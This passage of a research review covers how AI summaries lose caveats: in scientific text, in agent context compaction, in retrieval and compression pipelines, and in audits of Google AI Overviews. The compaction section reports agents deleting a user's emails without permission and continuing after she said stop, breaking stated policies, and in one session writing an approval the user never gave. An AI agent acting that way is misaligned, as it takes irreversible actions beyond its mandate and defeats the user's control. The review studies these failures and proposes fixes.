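These rates are hard to reconcile with those of Du and colleagues, although both groups tested Claude Haiku 4.5 on hospital notes. Belem and colleagues found that models made 25–30% of the most uncertain radiology sentences more certain, while Du and colleagues found that roughly 40% of surviving phrases became definite. When Belem and colleagues tested whole radiology reports, certainty changed in only 2–5% of matched sentences. Most of the gap between the studies probably comes from the choice of sentences, since many sentences in a report contain no hedge.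 Some may come from negations that Du and colleagues' software misread. Belem and colleagues call their whole-document results preliminary because they haven't fully checked that method against human judgments.

It is unclear why models make claims sound more certain. Belem and colleagues tested whether models strengthen the claims they already treat as true and found almost no relationship. Training may be the cause, since developers adjust models toward the answers people prefer, and people may prefer confident ones. Models may also have learned from science journalism, which often drops hedges. Tests of rewriting have not directly supported either explanation.

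### Newer models that add qualifications

There seems to be no direct replication of Peters and Chin-Yee's study on newer models. Grawitch tried their three prompts on ChatGPT 5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 and didn't reliably see the same changes, but he used only one source text, the study itself. Belem and colleagues tested some larger models from 2026. Claude Opus 4.7 changed the certainty of 56% of the newspaper versions, compared with 75% for the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. The largest GPT model they tested, GPT-5.4, did no better than the smallest.

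*Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues, 2026) compared human summaries with those of five models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. People rated the human summaries 0.17 to 0.51 points higher on a five-point scale for informativeness and faithfulness. The human summaries were also shorter relative to their sources, so lack of space can't explain why the models conveyed less. The study didn't count caveats, and newer versions of these models have since been released.

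The most recent evidence suggests that at least some models add caveats when revising text, rather than dropping them. Liao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Defensive Writing in GPT Models*, had 12 models revise 77 paragraphs from computer science papers to make them hold up under peer review. GPT-6-astra weakened or narrowed 38% of the original claims and retracted another 8%. In paragraphs analyzing results, it added 1.3 qualifications per 100 words that the given text didn't support, compared with 0.04 in the originals. Claude Opus 5.5 added almost none.

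When the prompt asked only for polishing, none of the models added unsupported qualifications. When the prompt asked for a scientifically accurate paragraph, GPT-6-astra added about 80% as many as when the prompt mentioned peer review. Asking for accuracy therefore made GPT-6-astra narrow claims. Peters and Chin-Yee found that it made most of the models they tested with such a prompt broaden claims more often, but those models were summarizing text rather than revising it.

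Two doctoral students compared GPT-6-astra's changes with the full papers and found that its retractions mostly fixed overstated claims. Most of the qualifications it added gave a careful reader no new information, and people in a small study found the revised paragraphs harder to read.

Qualifications that a model adds can't replace the ones in the source. A model could drop "unless there is evidence of compromise" and add "these rules may not suit every organization". The number of caveats would stay the same, but the summary would omit what a service should do when passwords are stolen. Liao and colleagues measured what happened to the researchers' claims and how many unsupported qualifications the models added, but not whether the summaries kept the researchers' own caveats.

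### Summaries of medical guidance

These rates may not apply to guidance, because research findings and clinical notes contain many hedges, while guidance relies more on scope conditions and exceptions. *No significant differences between large language model prompting strategies and human experts* (2026) compared how well models and experts summarized guidance, using an agreed set of recommendations on rehabilitation after injuries to the meniscus (knee cartilage). The models' summaries generally got high ratings, which did not differ significantly from the experts'. But a summary can get a high overall rating and still omit an exception, and the comparison could have missed a real difference between the models and the experts.

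*MEDAI-LLM-SUMM*, a checklist for reporting studies of medical summarization by language models, cites work by Van Veen and colleagues in which models' summaries of clinical text were as good as those of medical experts in 45% of cases and better in 36%. It also cites a review of 30 such studies, only one of which analyzed the risks to patients. Without that analysis, a summary that omits a dangerous drug interaction can score as well as one that omits a minor detail.

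## Experiments on AI agents that summarize their own instructions

In the tests so far, models wrote summaries for people, who could go back to the source. An AI agent also writes summaries for itself and then works from them instead of the original. If a summary omits a standing rule, such as "show me every draft before sending", the agent may have no other reminder of it. Researchers can check both whether the summary includes the rule and what the agent did next.

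### How compaction works

At every step, an agent's software sends the model the session's history, including the user's messages, the model's replies and the contents of any files or emails the agent has opened. Compaction starts when this history reaches a set length. Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues report in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026) that coding agents usually compact at 90–95% of the context window. But *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (2026) describes one agent that compacts at 50% of the window and another that compacts at 85%.

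The software then sends the history to a model, usually the one doing the task, and asks for a summary. The summary replaces the history, and the agent continues from there. When the window fills again, the model summarizes a text that starts with its previous summary.

Agents build new summaries from earlier ones, even though the full transcript is often still in storage. The reason given in *Context Compaction Theory* (Tirmazi, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) is cost and time, since making one long summary of an 800,000-token history with a leading model would cost about $13 and take 26 minutes. As a result, a rule that is missing from one summary can't return in the next unless someone repeats it. OpenAI's coding agent Codex warns users that "long threads and multiple compactions can cause the model to be less accurate".

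Which instructions survive also depends on the wording of the summary prompt and on which text the software leaves unsummarized. Anthropic's standard prompt asks for "anything that would be helpful" for continuing the task and doesn't mention rules. The prompt used by OpenClaw, a popular open-source agent, includes a section for "Constraints & Preferences". According to *Prune the Summary, Not the History* (2026), OpenClaw's software also puts the user's task at the top of the list of pending requests and limits the summary to 16,000 characters. The software tested in *Beyond Token Savings* (2026) is safer for early rules because it keeps the system prompt and the first task instruction word for word and compresses only what follows. The system prompt is a fixed block of instructions that the software sends with every request.

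### The deleted emails

In February 2026, Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, asked her OpenClaw agent to look through her inbox and suggest what to archive or delete. She added "don't action until I tell you to", but the agent started deleting emails. In posts reproduced by the blogger Willison (2026), Yue explained that this had worked well on a small test inbox, but her real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, and the agent "lost my original instruction". She told it to stop several times, then ran to the computer to end the processes by hand.

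The explanation comes from Yue, and the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) attributes it to her. Her screenshot shows the deletions but not the summary. It also shows that the agent continued after she wrote "Do not do that" and "Stop don't do anything". A lost rule can't explain why it continued, because she sent those messages after the deletions had begun.

According to Tom's Hardware's *AI tool OpenClaw wipes the inbox of Meta's AI Alignment director*, when Yue asked the agent what had happened, it replied that she had a "right to be upset" and that it would make her request a permanent rule. The reply doesn't show whether her request was still in the agent's summary when it deleted the emails.

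Retellings of the incident left out some details. Ahmed (2026), in *The world’s largest tech gathering is talking about ‘accountability laundering’*, quotes the researcher Kate Crawford as saying that the agent "deleted her entire inbox", but the commands in the screenshot targeted old emails and excluded those on a keep list.

### Whether losing a rule changes what an agent does

Wang and colleagues recreated the incident with an inbox of 460 emails, too many for the agent to read before compaction. The agent, which ran on the open model gpt-oss-120b, was instructed to suggest deletions but not to delete anything until told to. After compaction, a script sent messages such as "Continue", none of which authorized a deletion. No agent deleted anything before compaction. Afterwards, agents deleted emails in 30 of 100 sessions. When the first message after compaction repeated the rule, they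 did so in 13 of 100.

These 100 sessions came from only 20 summaries, because the researchers continued each summary with five different messages. Five of the summaries kept the rule. Agents deleted emails in 28 of the 75 sessions whose summary lacked the rule (37%) and in 2 of the 25 whose summary kept it (8%). This suggests that losing the rule made deletions more likely, but five summaries are too few to estimate by how much.

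*Governance Decay* (Chen, 2026) isolates the effect more clearly, using nine workplace scenarios. Each one states a policy, such as not emailing anyone outside the company. Unrelated work follows, and then the user asks for something the policy forbids. Software checks what the agent does, for example by reading the recipient's address, so the results don't depend on anyone's interpretation.

None of the seven models broke the policy when they had the full history. After compaction they broke it in 30% of runs, compared with 47% when the scenario included no policy. The rate after compaction ranged from 0% for GLM-5.1 to 59% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Kimi-K2.5, with 27 runs per model.

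Agents never broke the policy when the summary kept it, but broke it in 38% of runs when the summary dropped it. Those figures include some test conditions other than ordinary compaction, but a separate check of 81 compaction runs gave similar results (0% and 40%).

GLM-5.1 broke the policy in 60% of runs when the summary omitted it. Chen then put the policy back into the same summaries, changing nothing else, and the rate fell to 0%. The omission must therefore have caused the violations.

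GLM-5.1's good record came from its summaries. It broke the policy in 53% of runs when it worked from DeepSeek's summaries, compared with 7% when it worked from its own. DeepSeek broke the policy in 13% of runs with GLM's summaries and 93% with its own. These four percentages are each based on 15 runs. The software also affects the results, as GLM-5.1 broke the policy in 70% of 20 runs with LangMem, a published tool for summarizing an agent's history.

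Dropping a rule from the summary seems to matter much less when the agent has no incentive to break it. Salle and colleagues had coding agents rebuild existing programs under three rules: no copying the original, no internet access, and no deriving the new program from the original or wrapping the original. They checked whether agents broke each rule between one compaction and the next, excluding runs in which the agent had already broken a rule before the first compaction. Agents broke rules that the summary had dropped in 0.6% of cases and rules it had kept in 0.3%.

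In real coding sessions, agents violated 7 of the 24 instructions that compaction had dropped and that became relevant again (29%), and 26 of the 137 that survived (19%). This difference could be due to chance. Compaction also can't explain most of the violations by Claude Opus 4.6, because in 10 of the 12 runs in which it broke a rule, it did so before the first compaction.

The two studies are compatible because all of Chen's scenarios end with a request to do the forbidden thing. The 38% is therefore the risk when an agent is asked to do something that a dropped rule prohibited, and it does not measure how often that happens in ordinary work.

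The harm also depends on what an agent would do without the rule. Chen found that compaction raised violations by 50 percentage points for local policies, such as a spending limit or a requirement to write emails only in English, but by 6 points for general safety norms, such as not deleting a company's live database. Chen attributes the difference to training, which makes models refuse many dangerous requests even if nobody has stated a rule. The difference in violations therefore doesn't show that summaries drop local policies more often.

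Wang and colleagues' data on rules from real software projects are consistent with this. One method of shortening the history kept fewer than 1% of the rules, but the model chose the permitted option 80% of the time, and 98% of the time when the researchers added the rule back at the end.

### How often rules survive

For their main test, Wang and colleagues wrote 15 standing rules and inserted them into long histories of chats, tool use and web research. Each rule came at the start and began with "For the rest of this session". On average, 17% survived compaction, but this average covers very different methods.

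| Method | Tool use | Web research | Chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two methods that only delete text | under 1% | 0% | 0% |
| Three open models, Anthropic's prompt | 2–19% | 1–8% | 1–3% |
| gpt-oss-120b, OpenClaw's prompt | 36% | 20% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4-mini, Anthropic's prompt | 54% | 26% | 28% |
| GPT-5.4-mini, OpenClaw's prompt | 88% | 98% | 7% |

Without the two methods that write no summary, the average rises from 17% to 23%. It is 9% for the open models and 50% for GPT-5.4-mini, even though GPT-5.4-mini summarized histories more than twice as long. The 17% average therefore depends on the mix of methods and models tested, and is a poor guide to any one agent.

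The chat histories are the least realistic, since each one joins about 128 separate conversations on similar topics. A summarizer could easily treat a rule from the first conversation as out of date, even though its wording shows that it still applies. Wang and colleagues collected 126 rules from real projects, which avoid this problem, along with the histories of coding agents that had worked under them. No method kept more than 29% of these rules.

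A rule can also lose its effect without compaction. With the full chat history, including the rule, gpt-oss-120b chose the permitted one of two options only 59% of the time, compared with 51% when there was no rule. Compaction therefore had little room to reduce compliance in these chats. Qwen3-30B-A3B complied more often after compaction. It chose the permitted option 46% of the time with full tool-use histories and 60% with summaries of them, although the summaries had kept fewer than one rule in five.

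Salle and colleagues tested more capable models and again found large differences between them. In the program-rebuilding task, the first summary omitted an average of 0.92 rules out of three, even though the prompt explicitly asked for constraints that should persist. Across all summaries, Claude Opus 4.6 omitted an average of 0.51 rules, GPT-5.4 omitted 1.76 and GPT-5.3-Codex omitted 2.73.

The average number of missing rules rose to 1.93 by the tenth summary and 2.65 by the thirtieth. Some of this rise may come from the changing mix of models. Claude compacted least often of the three, so later summaries came increasingly from the GPT models, which omitted more rules from the start. In Chen, violations rose from 0% to 78% over four rounds of compaction, which is further evidence that the damage accumulates.

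Models are more likely to drop rules when they summarize longer histories. The best open model kept about 90% of the rules when it summarized tool-use histories of 10,000 tokens, but 36% at 100,000 tokens. The summaries hardly grew with the length of the history, and at 100,000 tokens the average history was 182 times as long as its summary.

When Chen cut the summary limit from 300 words to 15, the share of policies preserved in the summaries fell from 88% to 23%, and violations rose from 7% to 28%. The direction of these changes is consistent with rate-distortion theory, but 15 words is unrealistically short. Chen also used a tight limit in the main test, so the overall violation rate of 30% is probably higher than it would be with longer summaries of the same scenarios.

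A rule's position in the history also had a large effect. With OpenClaw's prompt, gpt-oss-120b kept 36% of rules from the start of tool-use histories, 57% from the middle and 80% from the end. Wang and colleagues think this is because the request for a summary comes right after the history. When they halved the history's length, retention rose from 36% to 59% for rules at the start but barely changed for those at the end. For agents, early rules are therefore at greater risk, and Yue gave hers before the agent read the emails that filled its context window.

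Users can somewhat increase the chance that a rule stays in the summary by changing how they word it. Introducing a rule with "This is an important constraint" raised retention from 9% to 22% for gpt-oss-120b with Anthropic's prompt. Repeating the rule also helped, although the benefit levelled off after about 30 repetitions.

### Whether summaries drop rules more often than requests

Salle and colleagues used 44 real sessions between people and a coding agent to compare the loss of rules with that of other instructions. A language model listed 269 instructions that users had given before a compaction and that still applied. It then judged whether the next summary had kept each instruction, and sorted the instructions by type.

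| Type of instruction | Dropped | Kept |
|---|---|---|
| Feature requests (what to build) | 6% | 94% |
| Process rules (how to work) | 36% | 64% |
| Prohibitions and other limits on what to change | 37% | 63% |
| All 269 instructions, including other types | 19% | 81% |

The summaries dropped process rules and prohibitions about six times as often as feature requests. But the gap in retention was smaller, with both kinds of rule about two-thirds as likely to be kept as feature requests. The selective-loss ratio, defined here as the retention rate for rules divided by the rate for feature requests, was 0.68 for process rules and 0.67 for prohibitions.

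This is the most direct measure of selective loss so far, because the rules and feature requests come from the same sessions and went through the same summaries. A weak model or a short summary could drop either kind. Salle and colleagues also left the main task off the list, so the study compares the rules with other details, such as a request for a warning that should appear under certain conditions.

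Feature requests still have an advantage because a summary can preserve them either by repeating the instruction or by reporting that the agent has built the feature. The judge accepted anything that would lead an agent to follow the instruction. An agent that obeys a restriction such as "don't touch the login page" has nothing to report. Some of the gap may come from this difference rather than from any tendency to treat restrictions as unimportant.

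Salle and colleagues suggest that models write down what they need to continue the task, and that rules are needed only to continue it correctly. The task scores they report fit this explanation. They varied how early, and therefore how often, compaction happened on three sets of long tasks, and the scores of Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 hardly changed. The exception was GPT-5.3-Codex, whose score for reproducing research papers fell from about 0.60 with late compaction to 0.38 with the earliest.

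A developer who looked only at scores could therefore miss the loss of rules. When Salle and colleagues assigned zero to every run in which an agent broke a rule, the average score fell as the number of compactions rose. But runs with many compactions are also longer, which gives agents more time to break a rule for other reasons.

The sixfold difference is based on small numbers, with 14 of 39 process rules lost and 6 of 96 feature requests. It also depends on language models at every step. A second judge from another developer counted 24.5% of the instructions as lost, compared with the first judge's 19%, but also found far more losses among rules and prohibitions than among feature requests. Both judges worked from the same list, so this check can't reveal instructions that the model that compiled the list missed or misunderstood.

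People checked some of the other judgments. In Wang and colleagues' study, a person agreed with the model judge on all 50 summaries in a sample. For the program-rebuilding task, a researcher labelled 110 summaries and mostly agreed with the judge. When they disagreed, the judge had usually counted a rule as kept when the researcher thought it was missing, so the true losses may be slightly larger than reported. Chen's judges agreed with one another only 62–83% of the time, and one marked every summary as having lost the policy, so Chen's survival rates are less certain than the violation rates, which came from software.

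### Keeping rules out of the summary

Asking more explicitly for rules to be kept helped, but retention remained low. When Wang and colleagues added an instruction to preserve every requirement that should govern future responses, retention in the chat histories rose from 1% to 25% for gpt-oss-120b and from 3% to 38% for Qwen3-30B-A3B.

Keeping the rules in a separate list produced much better results. A small model reads each user message as it arrives and decides whether it contains a rule meant to last. If so, the model adds the rule to the list, which the software attaches to the summary after compaction. The list kept 90–95% of the rules. The agent's model then chose the permitted option 93–96% of the time, up from about 54% with the summary alone. Processing a whole history took no more than 13 seconds.

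The small model probably owes much of its success to never having to find a rule in a long history. But the test rules were easy to recognize because they began with "For the rest of this session". Users often phrase lasting rules less clearly, and the researchers told the model to ignore doubtful cases, so it may miss more of these rules in practice.

Chen's method copies the policy word for word into the history after every compaction. Violations fell to 0% in all seven models, and the copied policy added about 47 tokens. It didn't make agents refuse everything, since they completed 99% of the permitted actions in a separate test, compared with 90% when the policy was somewhere in the full history. The method works only for rules that someone can state as a quotable sentence.

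Agents in Wang and colleagues' inbox test still deleted emails in 13% of sessions after a reminder. The difference may come from task length, since Chen's agents made one decision soon after reading the policy, while the inbox agents could continue for hundreds of steps after a single reminder. In one session, the agent itself wrote something resembling the user's approval and then deleted an email. In another, it asked for confirmation and deleted emails at the same time. The deletion tool did not require the user's approval. If it had, it would have blocked these deletions whatever the summary contained.

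Developers and users can also put rules where compaction doesn't reach them. In a test with three models, Chen found that compaction didn't raise violations when the policy was in the system prompt, but raised them by 50 percentage points when it was in a user's message. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* recommends reloading standing rules from their original files at every summary instead of relying on a paraphrase. After the deletions, Yue's agent saved her rule to a memory file that survives compaction. A rule given only in the chat lacks this protection until a person or the agent copies it into such a file.

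Any stored list also needs updating when users withdraw a rule or grant an exception, or the agent will become too restrictive. *When Do Summaries Become Instructions?* (2026) examines a related error, in which agents' summaries contain rules that nobody gave. One of its summary prompts has separate headings for rules and approvals, and asks for "the exact answer received" to each request for approval. Recording the user's exact words makes it harder for a summary to turn "suggest what to delete" into permission to delete, or a one-time refusal into a permanent ban.

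## Search and retrieval systems that shorten text before answering

When someone asks an AI search engine or a company chatbot a question, the software usually gives the model a few passages from a much larger collection, and sometimes it shortens those too. If a caveat is left out of the text the model receives, the model can't report it, even if it is good at preserving the caveats it reads. An agent that summarizes its own history, by contrast, reads its instructions before summarizing them.

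### How a dose can lose its warning

A typical system first splits each document into passages. *Pursuing Best Industrial Practices for Retrieval-Augmented Generation in the Medical Domain* (2026) uses passages of 256 tokens (words or fragments of words), or fewer than 200 English words. Longer passages bring in irrelevant material, while shorter ones may lack the context that readers need. The system then ranks the passages by how well they match the query and gives the model the best few.

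Suppose a patient leaflet for an invented migraine drug, Orvexil, contains four passages. Someone searches for "Orvexil dose adult migraine", and the system forwards the two passages that share the most words with the query.

| Passage | Query words matched | Reaches the model? |
|---|---|---|
| "The Orvexil dose for adults with migraine is one 50 mg tablet." | 4 of 4 | Yes |
| "Orvexil treats migraine in adults but does not prevent it." | 3 of 4 | Yes |
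| "Store Orvexil below 25°C." | 1 of 4 | No |
| "Do not take these tablets if you have ever had a heart attack." | 0 of 4 | No |

The warning ranks last, below the storage advice, because it calls the drug "these tablets" and doesn't mention doses or migraine. Most current systems compare meanings rather than exact words, so they might connect "tablets" with Orvexil, but the passage about the dose would still match a dose query better. Adding "heart attack" to the query would find the warning, but people who don't know about the risk have no reason to add it.

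The model can now answer "one 50 mg tablet", and the passages it received fully support that answer, so a faithfulness check against them would find no error.

Long technical documents often separate rules from their exceptions. *RAGSmith* (2025) gives the example of a manual that describes a safety override in section 2.3 and its exceptions in Appendix B. Even finding the exception may not be enough. *Towards Reliable Retrieval in RAG Systems for Large Legal Datasets* (2025) points out that an exception in a privacy policy may depend on a definition from much earlier in the document. Legal documents also repeat standard clauses almost word for word, which makes the right one harder to find.

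*CA-RAG* (2026) reports this kind of loss in worked examples from finance, healthcare and education. Ranking by relevance found passages on the right subject but repeatedly missed safeguards for sending data abroad, duties to respond to incidents and requirements to assess risks. These clauses apply to a whole agreement, so they may share few words with a query about one part of it. The examples don't show how often the problem occurs.

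### Cutting sentences and words

Some systems shorten the passages again after retrieval, to save money or to remove distractions. One method keeps only the most relevant parts. *EffComp* (2026) tested such a method on 1,000 questions. With one search tool, the method cut the retrieved text to about an eighth of its length, and the answering model's accuracy barely changed (32.6% before and 32.9% after). *K-COMP* (2025) found that compression generally helped models answer medical questions, because passages often contain irrelevant text.

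These results show that a system can discard a lot of text without giving more wrong answers. They provide little evidence about caveats, because a model that gives the correct dose gets full marks whether or not it received the warning.

*EffComp* also had three small language models check whether the original text supported the compressed version. On average, they found unsupported content in 25% of cases, compared with 34% and 53% for two rival methods that write new text. The 25% seems surprisingly high for a method that only selects existing text. The checkers may have made some mistakes, but some selections may also have changed the meaning. For example, cutting "in patients under 60" from a sentence broadens the claim without adding any words.

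A more drastic method deletes individual tokens. *Lossless Token Sequence Compression via Meta-Tokens* (2025) describes how the best-known family of tools, LLMLingua, does this. In the first version, a small language model estimates how predictable each token is, and the software deletes the most predictable ones. To build its successor, LLMLingua-2, the developers had GPT-4 compress texts and trained a small model to imitate its deletions.

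The first version of LLMLingua deletes predictable text, which is risky for safety guidance. It may delete much of a standard warning that appears in thousands of leaflets, while an unusual warning should survive better. This is an inference from how the method works, not a measured result. The weakness of LLMLingua-2 is that it will tend to drop whatever GPT-4 dropped.

Simpler tools delete words according to fixed rules. *Lexical Prompt Compression for Large Language Models* (2026) combines eleven such techniques for shortening users' requests. One deletes auxiliary verbs such as "may", so "may cause liver damage" would become "cause liver damage". The tool keeps "not", "no" and "never", because deleting them could reverse the meaning. But its most aggressive setting keeps only a few types of word, and it deletes "if" and "unless". "Do not take this medicine if you have kidney disease"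 would become roughly "not take medicine have kidney disease", which no longer states the condition, although a model might still infer it.

The shortening method affects which words disappear. *When Compression Helps and When It Hurts* (2026) compared three ways of shortening the written reasoning that developers use to train smaller models. LLMLingua-2 mostly deleted common function words and other ordinary content. Two methods based on predictability deleted far more numbers, mathematical symbols and words that mark logical steps, and these deletions coincided with severe reasoning failures. In a leaflet, similar deletions could remove doses and conditions.

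*An Empirical Study on Prompt Compression for Large Language Models* (2025) found that every method it tested appeared to increase the amount of made-up content in answers, mainly because information was missing. When a caveat is lost, the model may therefore fill the gap with a guess. In the tests of agents, two methods that only delete text kept under 1% of standing rules.

### Hedges in compressed video transcripts

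The most direct evidence on hedges comes from a September 2026 study, *Effects of Transcript Compression on LLM-based Medical Misinformation Detection*. It used transcripts of 74 long Japanese videos on subjects such as cancer treatment and vaccines. One researcher had labelled 64 of the videos as false or misleading and 10 as medically sound. The study tested how well a language model could distinguish the two kinds from the full transcript, a summary, retrieved passages, or health-related sentences that another model had extracted.

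| What the model read | Conversational hedges per word | Formal hedges per word | False videos judged sound | Sound videos judged sound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full transcript | baseline | baseline | 1 of 64 | 4 of 10 |
| Summary | fell | rose | 32 of 64 | 8 of 10 |
| Retrieved passages | fell | no significant change | 14 of 64 | 7 of 10 |
| Extracted sentences | no significant change | no significant change | 9 of 64 | 6 of 10 |

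Because these are rates per word, a fall means hedges disappeared faster than the rest of the text. In the summaries, conversational hedges fell from more than 45 per thousand words to 9. Formal hedges, such as "probably" and "in some cases", became more frequent but offset only a little of this loss. In the retrieved passages, formal hedges disappeared roughly in proportion to length.

The loss of conversational hedges may be less serious than it looks, because the list of hedges includes Japanese expressions for "kind of" and "I wonder", which speakers often use out of habit rather than to limit a medical claim. The retrieval tool, RAPTOR, groups passages and summarizes each group, so some of the hedges may have been removed by those summaries and not by the ranking.

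The extracted sentences kept their original wording, which would explain why the rate of hedges per word barely changed. But in eight videos that a researcher checked by hand, the extraction found only 192 of 845 health-related sentences (23%). Any hedges or exceptions in the other 653 were lost, and the rate per word doesn't reflect that loss.

The researchers conclude that the full transcript worked best, with the highest overall accuracy at 91%, but a model that called every video false would have scored 86% on this collection. With the full transcript, the model wrongly rejected six of the ten sound videos. When false and sound videos are weighted equally, average accuracy is 69% for full transcripts, 65% for summaries, 74% for retrieved passages and 73% for extracted sentences. With only ten sound videos, these differences could be due to chance. The clearer result is that compression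 made the model more likely to judge both false and sound videos as sound. Summaries and retrieved passages also contained a higher share of technical and institutional terms, which may have made false claims look more authoritative.

### Keeping related passages together

One remedy is to add context to each passage before ranking, which makes a caveat easier to find but doesn't guarantee that the system will include it. In the Orvexil example, the system could put the heading "Orvexil for migraine" above all four passages. The warning would then match two query words instead of none, the same number as the storage advice. It would still rank below the passage on what the drug is for, so a system that passes on two passages would still omit it.

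Another remedy is to search short passages but return longer ones. *Pursuing Best Industrial Practices for Retrieval-Augmented Generation in the Medical Domain* describes a version that searches passages of 128 tokens and returns the 256-token passages containing them. It also describes overlapping passages, each sharing 64 tokens with the next. Both methods help when a caveat is a sentence or two from the claim it limits, but not when the caveat is in an appendix.

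Splitting documents where the subject changes, rather than at a fixed length, can make a large difference. *Graph-Aware Late Chunking for Retrieval-Augmented Generation in Biomedical Literature* (2026) cites a test on clinical decisions in which adaptive splitting was 87% accurate and fixed-length splitting 50%. It also cites a 24-fold improvement on biomedical questions reported in *Breaking It Down* (2025), measured by a score that averages 1 divided by the rank of the correct passage. Because that score can't exceed 1, the comparison method must have scored below 0.042, which means it rarely ranked the right passage near the top. The gain over a competent system would be much smaller.

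Software can also follow a document's cross-references. *Think Inside the Chunk* (2026) does this for UN Regulation No. 152, on emergency braking in vehicles. Its software detects references to other headings and tables, then attaches the text they point to, along with anything that text refers to in turn. This method suits regulations, which usually state their cross-references. It wouldn't help with the Orvexil leaflet, where the dose passage doesn't refer to the warning.

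*CA-RAG* instead looks for the clauses the finished document will need, even if they don't resemble the query, and its worked examples contain far fewer omissions. For medicines, a similar system could always retrieve the contraindications along with the dose. Someone has to specify these links in advance, which is feasible for leaflets with standard sections but harder for general web pages. For a short leaflet, the simplest solution is to give the model the whole text.

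The figures for these remedies measure whether a system finds the right passage or gives the right answer, not how many more caveats reach the model.

### Unsupported claims in Google's AI Overviews

Google's AI Overviews are AI-written answers that appear above the ordinary search results. For *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026) sent Google 55,393 trending queries over 40 days in March and April 2026, which produced 7,583 Overviews. A language model split these into 98,020 claims and compared each with the pages its Overview cited.

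| Label | Share of claims | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Clear | 84.6% | A cited page directly supports the claim |
| Vague | 4.4% | The pages support it only in broader or less specific terms |
| Ambiguous | 1.4% | The pages conflict |
| Incorrect | 2.7% | A cited page contradicts the claim |
| Omitted | 7.0% | No cited page mentions the claim |

The last three labels add up to 11% of claims, but this figure doesn't measure how often caveats are lost. "Omitted" here means that the Overview makes a claim that is missing from the cited pages. Like other faithfulness checks, the method doesn't penalize an answer for leaving out a caveat.

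The method can even accept a claim that has lost its scope condition. Xu and colleagues give an example labelled "Vague", a label that counts as supported. In it, the Overview listed the 2026 Oscars as scheduled to end at around 10:30 p.m. One cited page gave that time for the 2025 ceremony, and another gave the usual length of ceremonies. The Overview had turned an estimate from earlier years into a schedule.

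The 11% figure may also overstate the share of unsupported claims. The researchers didn't collect the social media posts and videos that many Overviews cited. If those sources supported every doubtful claim in the Overviews that cited them, the rate would fall to about 5.3%. Some other apparent errors came from weather pages that had changed before the researchers downloaded them.

Health had the highest share of supported claims among the 19 subject categories, at 95%. But this figure comes from only 74 Overviews, and trending queries may differ from the questions people ask when they are ill. Xu and colleagues also cite an earlier audit, *Auditing Google's AI Overviews and Featured Snippets* (2025), as evidence of inconsistencies between Overviews and their sources on baby care and pregnancy.

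An audit by Oumi, an AI startup, agrees with the study by Xu and colleagues, though it sounds much more alarming. Oumi tested Overviews with short factual questions that have known answers. Of 1,609 Overviews from the newer of two Google models, 91% contained the right answer, but only 39% were both right and fully supported by their sources. Xu and colleagues found that 42% of Overviews were fully supported. The average Overview in their study made 13 claims, so even a small share of unsupported claims can leave most Overviews without full support.

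The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds* reports that Oumi did the study for the New York Times and that Google said it had "serious holes". From one Google model to the other, the share of right answers rose from 85% to 91%, but the share of right answers that the sources didn't fully support also rose, from 37% to 56%. Accuracy can therefore improve while support gets worse, and neither measures whether the answer left out a condition.

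### Health answers and their disclaimers

In January 2026, the Guardian reported both a plain error and a missing caveat in Google's AI Overviews. According to Health Tech World's *Google's AI health summaries risk patient harm, investigation reveals* (2026), an Overview told pancreatic cancer patients to avoid high-fat foods, which specialists said was the opposite of standard advice. Restoring a caveat wouldn't have fixed this error, because the main message was wrong.

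Google's AI Overviews gave normal ranges for liver blood tests without allowing for factors such as age, sex and ethnicity. In *Google ditches some AI health summaries after experts' alarm* (Gregory, 2026), experts called one such case "dangerous" and "alarming". A range that is right for one group can make a sick person's result look normal in another group, or a healthy person's result look abnormal, so omitting these factors could cause false reassurance or needless worry.

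Google's reported response shows why the two kinds of failure should be kept separate. ContentGrip's *Google removes AI Overviews on medical queries* reports that Google's clinicians reviewed the Guardian's examples and found the information often accurate and supported by reputable sources. The experts' criticism could still be right, because a range can match its source exactly and still mislead a reader it doesn't apply to.

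Google removed the Overviews for two queries about liver tests, as Gizmodo reported in *Google Pulls Some Health-Related AI Overviews* (2026). IBTimes UK's *Google AI Health Overviews May Fail Patients When Medical Advice Matters Most* (2026) reported that slightly reworded queries could still produce an Overview. Google declined to discuss individual removals but said it acts when summaries lack context or break its policies.

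In February, the Guardian reported that Google's AI Overviews showed no disclaimer with the first part of a health answer (reprinted in the Irish Examiner as *Google puts users at risk by downplaying health disclaimers under AI Overviews*). Users saw one only if they clicked "Show more" and reached the end, where it was in smaller, lighter type. The disclaimer told them to consult a professional and warned that AI responses may include mistakes.

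Google didn't deny this, but a spokesperson replied that Overviews often recommend medical attention in the answer itself "when appropriate". Both statements can be true, and the story doesn't report how often health answers include such advice.

A more prominent disclaimer might make readers more careful but, like the nonsense caveats in the experiments by Bott and colleagues, it wouldn't tell them what to be careful about. The same disclaimer also appears under sound answers, so it doesn't help readers tell which ones to doubt.

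### News answers from AI assistants

The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, and the BBC used human reviewers instead of software. Journalists from 22 organizations in 18 countries assessed more than 3,000 answers that ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity gave in 14 languages to questions about the news (EBU, 2025). They found at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers.

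That figure combines several kinds of failure, including inaccuracy, poor sourcing and confusing opinion with fact. The journalists also judged whether each answer gave enough context, so their method could penalize omissions, unlike an audit of supported claims. The full report by the EBU and BBC discusses context and over-confidence separately from accuracy.

Even the context score covers more than lost caveats. An answer could lack context because it presents an allegation as established, but also because it omits the history of a dispute, which doesn't qualify any claim. A reviewer looking for lost caveats would need to list the conditions in the source and check whether the answer keeps each one. The results also date from 2025, and developers have since replaced the models behind these assistants.

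### What outsiders cannot observe

Outside auditors can see the answer and its links, but not the passages the software gave to the model. If an answer about Orvexil lacks the warning, the system may have failed to retrieve it, the system may have deleted it while shortening the text, or the model may have received it and left it out. Each fault needs a different fix. The companies could identify the cause from their own records, if they keep them.

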